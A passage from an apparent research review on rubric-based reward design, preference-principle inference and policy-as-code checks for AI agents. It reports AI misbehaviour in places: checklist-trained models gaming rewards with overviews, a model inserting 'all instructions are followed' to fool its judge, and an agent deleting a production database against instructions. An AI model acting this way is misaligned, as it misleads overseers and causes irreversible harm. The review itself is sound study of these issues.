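*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner test, because it leaves the judge untrained and changes only the judge's instructions. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a written list of principles. The inverse method infers the principles from the judgements.

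For each pair, a language model proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each principle to every pair, either voting for one of the answers or marking the principle as irrelevant. The method discards principles that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs and ranks the rest by their correct votes minus their incorrect ones. The top few form the constitution.

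The researchers tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. They inferred principles from 65 pairs and used them to predict the choices in another 65. GPT-4o did about equally well with and without the principles, since its choices already matched most of the labels. The researchers therefore reversed all the labels so that most would conflict with the model's choices. GPT-4o then matched 27 per cent of the held-out labels without principles and 66 per cent with them. With 324 pairs in each half, the figures were 34 and 61 per cent.

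The principles therefore helped predict choices on new pairs, but more than a third of the predictions were still wrong. The results also depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing when given the same principles for the reversed labels.

### From what people chose to what they should choose

A rule that predicts people's choices does not show that they chose well. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume made the more general point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The refund records have the same limitation, because they show only what the software paid, which may differ from what the shop owed.

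Findeis and colleagues looked for biases by testing suspicious principles on about 13,000 choices. Under one principle, the judge selects the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". On Chatbot Arena, a collection of choices by members of the public, this principle applied to 97.1 per cent of 5,115 pairs and predicted 57.1 per cent of those correctly. Under another, the judge selects the answer that is too general and vague. That principle applied to 9.6 per cent of the pairs and was right in only 26.8 per cent of them, so the opposite principle, to avoid vague answers, would be right in about 73 per cent of them.

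Ranking rules by correct votes minus incorrect ones would put a bad rule, preferring overlong answers, above a good one, avoiding vagueness. The bad rule has a net gain of about 700 pairs because it applies almost everywhere, while the good one gains about 230. People may have chosen longer answers for containing more of what they needed, not for their length. Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles only correlate with the choices, and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well.

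The choices of two groups of people can also lead to contradictory rules. The rule of selecting the answer that emphasises neutrality over information predicted 58.0 per cent of the relevant choices in PRISM, whose conversations are often about controversial topics, but only 40.8 per cent in Chatbot Arena. The data cannot show which group a model should follow.

Some methods turn a description of what answers contain into a requirement with even less evidence. *QUBRIC* (2026) compares an answer from a stronger model with one from the model in training. Its instructions label as "Critical" whatever the stronger answer does well and the weaker one lacks. They give the same label to any content the two answers share, on the grounds that it is probably essential. If both answers opened with the same needless disclaimer, the rubric could require it.

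*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) also uses the difference between strong and weak models, but mainly to select criteria. It drops a criterion if the weaker model's answers pass it noticeably more often than the stronger model's. This removes many faulty criteria, but it could also remove a sound one about wordiness if the stronger model is wordier. The paper tests the result against expert-written rubrics, which is closer to a test of what answers ought to contain. Rubricon's rankings of answers matched the experts' rubrics 9 per cent better than the best competing method's did, in a comparison that included OpenRubrics.

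Defenders of mining can reply that a mined rule is only a candidate until a person approves it. Findeis and colleagues advise users to check the principles for harmful biases before applying them. A principle such as "prefer overlong answers" is as easy to find and delete as the bonus for bullet points in Huang and colleagues' judging programs. SpecProbe likewise lets developers decide whether the code, the comment or the check is wrong when a check fails.

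Richter and Wehrheim needed such a decision when a comment promised a square root that was precise up to a given error. The model took this to mean that the error must be smaller than the limit, but the reference program also allowed an error equal to it. Neither the comment nor the code settled which was right, so the researchers reported the inconsistency to the dataset's developers.

But review takes time. When Zhang and colleagues ran SpecProbe on 500 randomly chosen functions, 94 checks failed. Of these, 84 were false alarms, 7 involved ambiguous documentation and only 3 revealed a clear conflict between the documentation and the code. People can read a constitution of a few principles, but OpenRubrics has a separate rubric for each of about 35,700 requests. Reviewers also see only the rules on the list, so they have to notice any missing requirements on their own.

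A reviewer may not be able to spot a bad rule just by reading it. "No refunds on items priced at 50 or more" looks like a policy a shop might have. A reviewer could test it by asking what should happen when a customer returns an expensive item after five days. For a preference rule that favors longer answers, the equivalent test is a pair of answers in which the shorter one is better.

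## How do criterion scores become a training reward?

Checking an answer against a rubric produces one verdict per criterion, but reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer. The formula that combines the verdicts affects what the model learns, because answers with very different faults can receive the same number.

### Combining the verdicts

The most common formula is the weighted average that OpenBioRQ uses for its scores, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation:

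reward = Σ *wᵢcᵢ* ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

Here *w* is a criterion's weight and *c* is its verdict, 1 or 0. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a weighted sum as the general form of a rubric reward. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to search for sources and write long answers, the judge can also give half credit.

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. The rubric has one essential criterion, a warning about bleeding, and two extras. Four answers score as follows:

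| Answer | Warns of serious bleeding (weight 5) | Suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives (weight 3) | Uses plain language (weight 2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | yes | 0.2 |
| B | yes | no | no | 0.5 |
| C | no | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| D | yes | yes | no | 0.8 |

A rubric can also subtract points for faults. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, adds up the weights of all the criteria that apply, including negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive weights only. It then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. If the rubric above also had a criterion with a weight of −4 for inventing a dosage, that fault would lower answer D's score from 0.8 to 0.4. It would lower answer A's score to −0.2, which becomes 0. When every criterion is negative, the score starts at 1 and falls with each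 fault.

The alternative is implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one score. Gunjal and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10 and convert the score to a range from 0 to 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and each answer needs only one call to the judge, so 20,000 prompts with 16 answers each need 320,000 calls instead of millions. However, the score doesn't show how much the bleeding warning counted compared with the plain language.

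Scoring each criterion separately can also reduce the effect of the judge's random errors. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, a weighted average divides their variance by (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*². For weights of 5, 3 and 2, that is 100 ÷ 38, or about 2.6. The benefit can disappear if the errors are related, for instance when a confident tone makes the judge lenient on every criterion.

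### How GRPO uses the rewards

GRPO is the most common training algorithm among the methods in Shan and Shao's survey. The push it gives each answer, called the advantage, depends on how the answer's reward compares with the rest of its group. In the example, the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.21, which gives these advantages:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
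| A | 0.2 | −1.41 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.8 | +1.41 |

The algorithm makes every token (a word or part of a word) in answer D more likely and every token in answer A less likely. To keep the steps small, it calculates for each token the ratio *ρ* between the token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. The token then contributes

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*)

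to the quantity that training maximises, where *A* is the advantage and *ε* is often 0.2. Once a token in answer D has become 20 per cent more likely, making it more likely still brings no further benefit. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

The update uses only the total reward, so it cannot identify which part of an answer met a criterion. Answer D fails the plain-language criterion, but the update makes its technical phrases more likely along with its warning. The model learns to use plain language only over many comparisons, in which plainer answers tend to score slightly higher.

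Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as the scores above, so a difference too small for the judge to measure reliably can influence training as much as a large one. Bhattarai and colleagues warn about this effect in groups whose rewards are nearly equal.

For the same reason, it makes little difference to GRPO whether a rubric subtracts 4 points for inventing a dosage or awards 4 points for not inventing one. If *S* is the sum under the first version, the reward changes from *S* ÷ 10 to (*S* + 4) ÷ 14. This shifts and rescales every reward in the group in the same way, so the advantages don't change unless the first version raised a negative score to 0.

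If all the rewards in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate how often this happens with a pass-or-fail reward. If each of *G* answers passes with probability *p*, the chance that all pass or all fail is

*p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ

For eight answers and a pass rate of 0.1, the result is 0.43, so the model learns nothing from 43 per cent of its attempts at such a prompt. Partial credit reduces the problem by distinguishing between failed answers. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite search queries. With a pass-or-fail reward, the answers received different rewards in only 6.5 per cent of groups. A reward that combined a graded measure of the search results with a four-criterion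 rubric based on experts' judgements raised this to 44 per cent. It is unclear how much of the increase came from the rubric, because the measure of the search results also gave partial credit.

A criterion that every answer in a group meets adds the same amount to each reward, so it has no effect on the advantages. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) therefore instructs rubric writers to write criteria that still distinguish between broadly acceptable answers. But deleting an essential criterion because every answer now meets it would be risky, because the model could later stop meeting it without losing reward.

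### What an answer can trade away

In the warfarin example, B and C tie, so GRPO treats them as equally good. B gives the warning in technical language, while C is clear and friendly but leaves the warning out. If it is easier for the model to add a suggestion and simplify its wording than to recall the drug interaction, it can raise its reward without ever giving the warning.

Increasing the weight of the warning from 5 to 6 breaks the tie. The advantages become −1.4 for A, +0.2 for B, −0.2 for C and +1.4 for D. In general, each essential weight must be greater than all the non-essential weights combined to guarantee that an answer that meets all the essential criteria beats one that misses any of them.

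The weights Gunjal and colleagues used do not satisfy this condition. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. Their medical rubrics contain on average 2.6 important and 1.7 optional criteria, which together are worth about 2.3. An answer that misses an essential fact can therefore more than make up for it by meeting the important and optional criteria.

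One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer calculates a total need of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150, because rapid correction is risky. The rubric originally had numerical weights, with 22 points available and 1 point deducted for a pitfall. Suppose an answer cites the patient's data, calculates 780 and recommends giving it all at once. It earns 5 points for the formula and 3 for the data, and loses 1 for ignoring the risk, totaling 7. An answer that only says "about 150" earns 5. The weights used in training reverse the order, giving the unsafe answer 1.7 out of 5.3 and the short, safe one 1.9.

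A gate that cancels the reward when an essential criterion fails, like those in RLR³ and KWBench, prevents such trades. But it can give many different answers the same reward of zero. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining scores on three open models and six benchmarks. A veto rule and a rule based on the lowest criterion score both averaged roughly 3 to 4 points below a sum with equal weights. Using weights chosen by GPT-4o instead of equal weights changed the averages by less than a point.

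Their own method adjusts the weights during training. For each criterion, it estimates how fully the best answers in a group already meet it, as a value *P* from 0 to 1, and multiplies the criterion's weight by roughly (1 − *P*)². For criteria with *P* values of 0.9 and 0.4, the multipliers are 0.01 and 0.36, so the harder criterion gains influence relative to the easier one. The better of the method's two versions averaged 1.4 to 2.5 points above the best fixed rule.

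### Training with and without a rubric

In a 2026 ICLR paper from the data company Scale AI, Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics improve training by using GRPO to train the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They used the medical prompts, with rubrics written by GPT-4o, and about 20,000 science prompts, with rubrics written by o3-mini. Both rubric writers were given a reference answer for each question. GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

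The researchers tested explicit aggregation, implicit aggregation and a fixed list of four general criteria applied to every prompt. They also trained two baselines without rubrics. In one, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 with no further guidance. In the other, it compared the answer with the reference answer before scoring.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, and the four general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The paper's headline gain of "up to 31%" on HealthBench is a percentage of the simpler baseline's score, so it would raise a score of 24 to about 31. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain was up to 7%. The advantage over the baseline with reference answers was small.

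A further experiment indicates how much the reference answers contributed. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge with no guidance | 23.9 |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

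A reference answer alone accounted for 7.8 points of the 12-point gap between the weakest and strongest methods. Importance labels mattered less, and in another comparison the score was 37.2 with them and 38.8 without them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested checklists on 130,000 requests from real conversations. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers and requires only a record of which one is better. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 on each criterion 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could test a criterion exactly, they averaged the program's result with the larger model's score. They then calculated a weighted average of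 each answer's criterion scores and trained on the 40 per cent of answer pairs that differed most on at least one criterion.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two benchmarks measure how often its answers to general requests win a comparison.

| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
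|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Training with the same judge but no checklist made the model slightly worse on all five tests. The comparison with reward models is more mixed than the paper's title implies. Training with Skywork, a leading reward model, produced a much higher AlpacaEval score (44.8) and a slightly higher Arena-Hard score than training with checklists, but it lowered the results on IFEval and FollowBench, while checklists were more consistent across the tests. For the base version of the model, which had no instruction training, checklists raised the FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but training it to imitate example conversations instead raised the score to 55.8.

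Skywork picked the preferred answer on RewardBench more often than the checklists did, but it was a less consistent training signal. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a check will work as a reward.

### Writing rubrics for training

Viswanathan and colleagues compared two ways to produce a checklist. The direct method, like TICK, draws the questions from the request alone, so the questions may just repeat it. In the candidate-based method, four models of different sizes answer the request. A larger model then lists the ways an answer could fail and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100.

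In a manual review of 50 requests, the candidate-based list was preferred for 56 per cent and the direct one for 38 per cent. The candidate-based items were also more often atomic (90 against 68 per cent). The models trained on the two kinds of list did equally well on InFoBench, but the one trained on candidate-based lists scored higher on FollowBench (75.3 against 72.8) and IFEval (78.6 against 76.9). The model trained on direct lists scored slightly below the untrained model on IFEval.

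Early on, the researchers saw signs of reward hacking. Models trained on the checklists sometimes gave a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. An overview can touch on every checklist item without doing what the user asked. The researchers therefore added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist. It requires the answer to address the request directly, leave out irrelevant material, and use a suitable tone.

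In the Meta study *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, to write rubrics, using several thousand rubrics collected from human experts. They then compared the model's criteria with experts' criteria for other prompts using F1, which combines the share of the model's criteria that the experts had also written with the share of the experts' criteria that the model found. Training raised F1 from 0.639 to 0.790, so the model still missed some of the experts' criteria, added some of its own, or both.

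### Training the judge

Meta's researchers also trained the judge, which they call a rubric verifier. Human experts marked whether answers met each criterion and explained why. The researchers first trained the verifier, another copy of Llama 4 Maverick, to imitate these assessments on about 5,000 prompts. They then trained it on about 14,000 more, rewarding it for matching the experts' yes-or-no verdicts. Its F1 against human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and to 0.728 after the second, close to OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723.

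The researchers used the rubric generator and the verifier to train a third copy of the model to follow instructions. The AdvancedIF benchmark contains 1,645 conversations with prompts and rubrics written by people, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. After training, the model's pass rate rose from 51.4 to 58.1 per cent. Its score on MultiChallenge, a separate test of long conversations, rose from 37.4 to 40.3.

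The reward in this training was 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise. When the researchers instead rewarded the share of criteria met, the benchmark score was only 53.6. This partial credit scored higher on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4 against 56.4), but on complex single requests it lowered the model's score from 60.7 to 49.8. The researchers report an average of 55.7 for a mixture of the two rewards, but the three category scores they give for it average 52.8.

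These results seem to conflict with Bansal and colleagues' case for partial credit, but the starting points differ. By their formula, a model that passes a prompt half the time will produce eight answers with the same result less than 1 per cent of the time, so a strict reward still gives it plenty to learn from. The strict reward also matches the benchmark's scoring rule, which may explain part of its advantage.

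In early runs, the trained model added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving a high reward. The trained verifier was harder to fool than the original model. The researchers also added two criteria to every rubric, one against such self-praise and the other against answers that break off mid-sentence.

### What AI laboratories report

The AdvancedIF paper is a first-hand account of rubric training at a large AI laboratory, but it describes a research experiment, not how Meta trained a released model. For its V4 models, DeepSeek says it trained specialist models with supervised learning and GRPO, then combined them into one. According to Kili Technology, which supplies training data, DeepSeek also used a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify, which still required rubric-guided evaluation data. This account is second-hand,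 and Kili has a commercial interest in such data.

### Gains on rubric-scored and independent tests

A model's rubric score can rise because its answers are better or because they suit the judge and the style of the criteria. Tests with fixed answers or programmed rules help distinguish the two, because they do not depend on a judge's opinion of the writing. The table compares gains over the model before rubric training, in percentage points. The row for Huang, Zhao and colleagues uses their Qwen3-8B results with fixed weights chosen by GPT-4o.

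| Experiment | Rubric-scored test | Gain | Independent test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and colleagues | New questions, same judge | 45.6 | GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.9 |
| | | | MATH | 2.8 |
| | | | GPQA Diamond | 8.1 |
| Huang, Zhao and colleagues | HealthBench | 10.8 | GPQA Diamond | 3.0 |
| He, Li and colleagues | AdvancedIF | 6.7 | IFEval | 0.1 |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | InFoBench | 6.0 | IFEval | 1.3 |

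The rubric-scored gain is larger in every experiment, but the difference does not measure reward hacking. Llama 4 Maverick already scored 89.9 on IFEval, so it had little room to improve. A multiple-choice test also cannot show whether a model got better at explaining a treatment or warning about its risks, skills a medical rubric may reward.

The contrast is greatest in the work of Bhattarai and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, who trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions and rubrics that a model had derived from scientific documents. The judge could see the source passage, but the model being trained could not. The rubric score rose from 26.1 to 71.7 per cent. The same judge scored answers in both training and testing, and the researchers did not compare its verdicts with those of people or another judge. The improvement on GPQA Diamond is evidence that the model learned more than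 how to score well with that judge. However, its GPQA Diamond score started at 24.2 per cent, about what guessing would achieve with four options, and the result comes from a single training run.

The choice of judge also matters when people wrote the test criteria. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments GPT-4o-mini judged both the training answers and the test answers. If GPT-4o-mini consistently prefers a certain style, training could exploit that preference and raise the test score without improving the answers.

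Rao and Callison-Burch ran a small experiment and checked the result with a second judge. They trained Qwen3-4B for 50 steps on part of a set of 402 AdvancedIF prompts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, which cost about $12. On the 81 prompts they held back, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This gain is probably inflated, because they chose the best of ten saved versions of the model using those same 81 prompts. When GPT-5.4-mini judged new answers from the original and trained models, the gain was 0.023, which could be due to chance. The improvement on IFEval was not statistically significant either. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while the model still failed some of the criteria on content and facts.

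## How are written policies turned into checks on running AI agents?

Training on a rubric changes how a model tends to behave, but it cannot guarantee that a particular action will follow a rule. This matters most for agents, which are language models that use tools to do things like pay a refund, change a patient's record or delete a file. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. The instructions were only text in the agent's prompt, and Baracaldo argues that an access rule enforced outside the model could have prevented the deletion. Policy-as-code is the practice of writing policies as programs that permit or refuse an action before it takes effect.

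### From a clause to a refusal

The first step is to find the passages that oblige or forbid something. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) presents Policy-to-Tests, a pipeline that looks for words of obligation, exceptions, deadlines and thresholds. It works on whole paragraphs because single sentences often lost a qualification stated nearby, and overlapping passages produced duplicate rules. A language model then fills in a record for each rule, listing who must comply, under what conditions, with what exceptions, and what evidence would show compliance. One sentence can contain several rules. Prose2Policy, a tool described in *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), produces two rules from a sentence that lets nurses read prescriptions but not change them.

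The next job is to fix the terms. Suppose a shop tells its support agent to "refund only in exceptional cases".

| Word | What the shop's system records | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| refund | Calls to the refund tool, with the amount | Whether store credit counts |
| only | Nothing, but a program can refuse by default | Whether a manager can override the refusal |
| exceptional | Delivery date, lost parcels, reported defects | Which circumstances are exceptional |
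| cases | Order and customer numbers | Whether a case is an item, an order or a customer |

The program cannot apply "exceptional" until someone lists the exceptions. The shop might settle on this rule:

allow the refund if the parcel was lost, or the customer reported a defect within 30 days, or a manager approved it; otherwise refuse

A program can check this exactly, but the rule no longer matches the clause. A customer returning a wedding present after the wedding was cancelled is refused, which is a false reject if the shop would have called that exceptional. A customer who reports a defect in every order gets a refund each time, which is probably a false accept. For manager approval, the program checks only that the approval exists, and a person judges whether the case deserves it. The shop could also give that decision to an LLM judge.

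A model or a programmer then writes the rule in a formal language. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for rules about who may do what. One model drafts the rules. A program rejects drafts with syntax errors, unknown fields, contradictions or rules that have no effect, and another model compares the draft with the original text. Prose2Policy does something similar in Rego, another policy language, and also generates tests.

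*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a Python function together with preconditions and postconditions. The system prompts the user to resolve ambiguities, tests the function, and then uses a program verifier to prove that the function satisfies the conditions. If no user is available, the system picks the interpretation it finds most plausible, so for the shop it would choose a meaning for "exceptional" without user input.

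Finally, some checks have to run before the agent's action takes effect. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a retail rule that credit for a cancelled order must go back to the original payment source. The system generates a function that takes the order number, the payment source and the refund's destination, and compares the last two before a cancellation goes through. If they differ, the agent receives an explanation and can try again. Checks on the agent's reasoning run alongside it without slowing it down, but an action that changes records has to wait for its check to finish.

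The function returns "unknown" if it lacks a value, such as the payment source. Under Bhat and colleagues' definition, a run complies as long as no rule evaluates to false, so "unknown" is not a violation. Mondl and colleagues' system handles errors more cautiously, blocking the action if the policy engine fails.

### What the five systems achieved

The five systems translated different kinds of text and measured success differently, so their results do not form a ranking.

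| System | Text translated | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose2Policy | 485 access rules in English | Rules that compile; generated tests passed | 95.3% of accepted rules compiled; 82.2% passed positive tests and 98.9% negative ones |
| Policy-to-Tests | Laws and standards, including HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Violations on 60 prompts, for three HIPAA rules | Fell from 34% to 5% |
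| Cedar pipeline | An 88-rule policy for an agent handling medical records | Recorded runs blocked | 30–58% of ordinary runs; 72–86% of adversarial ones |
| interwhen | A telecom company's rulebook, among others | Tasks completed correctly and with the required actions | Rose from 32.2% to 87.7% |
| VeriGuard | Security requests for ten kinds of agent | Attacks that succeed; tasks completed | Attacks fell from 51.9% to 0; tasks rose from 42.1% to 63.3% |

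Most of interwhen's gain came from outside the policy text. With checks generated from the rulebook alone, the open model Qwen3-30B went from 32.2 to 42.1 per cent. Adding rules based on the agent's recorded failures raised this to 71.1, and adding a small model that read each request and listed the tool calls it required raised it to 87.7. One written rule allowed topping up a customer's data by at most 2 GB, but the benchmark's expected answer was exactly 2 GB. Bhat and colleagues reasonably treat this as an incomplete policy, but a check for exactly 2 GB enforces the benchmark's answer and would reject a 1 GB top-up that the written rule permits.

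The block rates for the Cedar pipeline are harder to interpret. Mondl and colleagues used MedAgentBench, a set of medical-record tasks for which other researchers had written an 88-rule policy and hand-coded 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through their own larger rule set and took the higher block rate as a sign of broader coverage. It could equally mean that the rules were too strict, because nobody labelled which blocks were correct. Across three versions of the ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 94 to 100 per cent of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, so an agent that behaved this way could do almost nothing except look things up.

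A live agent might do better than a recorded one because it could respond to a refusal by doing what the rule requires. Two of the rules that triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete, and they warn that developers tend to switch off protections that get in the way.

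Bhat and colleagues' checks blocked too much when they were based on a vague policy. The policy included a warning against "calling tools before obtaining the necessary information" but didn't define what was necessary. The checks raised the safety score on that benchmark from 48.8 to 58.3 per cent, but the agent became less helpful on tasks it could have completed safely.

### Tests written from the same reading

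Prose2Policy produced code that compiled for 95.3 per cent of the 389 statements it accepted as clear access rules, or 76.5 per cent of all 485 statements. Compiling shows only that the code is valid Rego.

The generated tests check the code's behaviour with requests that the rule should allow (positive tests) and requests that it should refuse (negative tests). The code refuses by default, and a program that refused everything would pass every negative test, so the 98.9 per cent pass rate on those tests is weak evidence that the code applies the rule correctly. The 82.2 per cent pass rate on positive tests is more informative. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failures to the test generator rather than the code. If they are right, the tests that passed are also less reliable evidence.

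The larger problem is that the code and the tests come from the same extracted elements. Suppose the policy lets nurses read the prescriptions of patients on their own ward, and the model misses the words about the ward:

| Request | Written policy | Generated code | In the generated tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse reads a prescription on her ward | allow | allow | yes |
| Porter reads a prescription | refuse | refuse | yes |
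| Nurse reads a prescription on another ward | refuse | allow | no |

The code passes both tests because the misreading that caused the fault also removed the test that would have found it. For this reason, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to have separate models or people write the tests. A separate model would help only if it did not make the same mistake.

The HIPAA experiment has a similar weakness. Datla and colleagues added three rules to an assistant, covering permitted uses of health information, genetic data in insurance decisions and paid marketing. An LLM judge then decided whether each response complied with the extracted rule. The drop from 34 to 5 per cent is good evidence that the assistant followed the extracted rules more often. But if an extracted rule had left out an exception in the law, the judge would not have applied that exception either.

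Datla and colleagues also compared their extracted rules with rules that people had written from the same documents, which can expose misreadings. The pipeline was fairly good at finding the passages that contained rules, with F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.84. But the contents of the rules' fields, such as conditions and exceptions, had an average similarity of only 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the rules as closely matching the human ones. Recurring errors included dropped qualifiers and blurred distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall".

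The policy documents also limit what a check can do. The pipeline marked 86 per cent of the HIPAA rules as testable, compared with 33 per cent of those from the EU's AI Act. A tester could check 31 of the 77 HIPAA rules by looking at a system's inputs and outputs, but none of the 51 from the AI Act. The testable AI Act rules need other evidence, such as logs or configuration files.

### When does the code mean the same as the text?

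*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, proposes mutual entailment as the standard for a correct translation. In every situation the deployed system can reach, the formal policy must allow exactly the actions that the natural-language policy allows. The code that let a nurse read prescriptions on another ward fails this standard.

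Nobody can check this directly, the paper argues, because natural language is ambiguous at every level. Comparing *N* with *P* requires an interpretation of *N*, and an automated interpreter can only give a probable answer. The paper identifies three open problems:

- **Grounding:** The formal policy needs definitions for concepts that the text takes for granted, such as which data are sensitive or, for the shop, which cases are exceptional.
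- **Checkability:** Restricting the form of the text or the code might make comparisons between them more reliable, but it is unclear whether this would be enough for a meaningful guarantee.
- **Synthesis:** A translator should come with a limit on how far its code can diverge from the text, and should be able to update the code as the agent's task changes.

A formal proof can show that a check matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the written policy. In one version of interwhen, a model writes a specification of the policy in Lean, then the checks, then machine-checked proofs that each check agrees with its part of the specification. This version scored 83.8 per cent on the telecom tasks, close to the 87.7 per cent for Python checks that people had validated. With the proofs, a person has to review only the specification instead of all the code. That review is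 necessary because if the policy states 14 days and the specification states 30, the proof will still succeed. VeriGuard's proofs likewise depend on the user confirming that the generated conditions express what the user meant.

### When several people encode the same law

If a text had one obvious translation, people working separately would produce code that behaved the same way. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act in a logic language for obligations, permissions and exceptions. In the first week, the assistants worked alone on the exceptions for research, criticism, parody and news. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on the key terms, then worked alone on other provisions. The table shows the average overlap between pairs of coders, before and after the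 researchers standardised the names and repaired rules that would not run.

| | Week 1 (%) | Week 2, with agreed terms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.3 | 57.6 |
| Rules, as written | 0 | 1.0 |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.6 | 84.9 |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.9 | 38.7 |

Even with an agreed vocabulary and cleaned code, fewer than two in five rules matched. This figure overstates the disagreement about meaning, because the program compared the text of the code. If one coder wrote "if A or B, then C" as one rule and another wrote it as two, the program would count them as different. Coders also differed in how much detail they used. One participant covered "research or study" with a single term, where another used eight. The change between weeks may also not show that the meeting helped, since the provisions were different and there were only three coders.

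*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) repeated the exercise on the same Act with two groups of four. The participants followed a fixed method for building each term from sentence patterns, such as subject, verb and object. The paper reports a significant improvement over the earlier experiment.

An older experiment compared what the programs did instead of how they looked. According to Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, researchers gave 52 programmers the recorded speeds from an hour-long commute and the speed limits, and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. A driver who stays over the limit for a minute has committed one offence or dozens, depending on how the programmer counts. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) adds that some of the variation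 came from whether programmers enforced the letter of the law or tolerated minor infractions, as its intent might allow. All but one of the programmers said they would not drive on roads policed by their own programs, and the other would agree if he could add a secret exception for himself.

In *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), fifteen teams each turned part of the US bankruptcy code into an advice tool. Six of the teams paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student, but even these mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and made the law seem stricter than it is. The participants did not notice the errors.

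These studies show that one person's code is a poor answer key for judging a model's translation, although they were small studies of people, and a language model may make different mistakes. Datla and colleagues used two annotators and a senior reviewer to produce their answer key, which is safer, but the annotators' agreement on some fields was only moderate.

### Code or a model that reads the policy

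An organisation could skip the translation and have an LLM monitor read the policy as prose before each action. Miculicich and colleagues tested this with a guardrail that received the same input as VeriGuard but asked a model directly whether the agent was complying. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, both reduced the success rate of attacks to zero with all four models tested. VeriGuard's agents completed more of their tasks:

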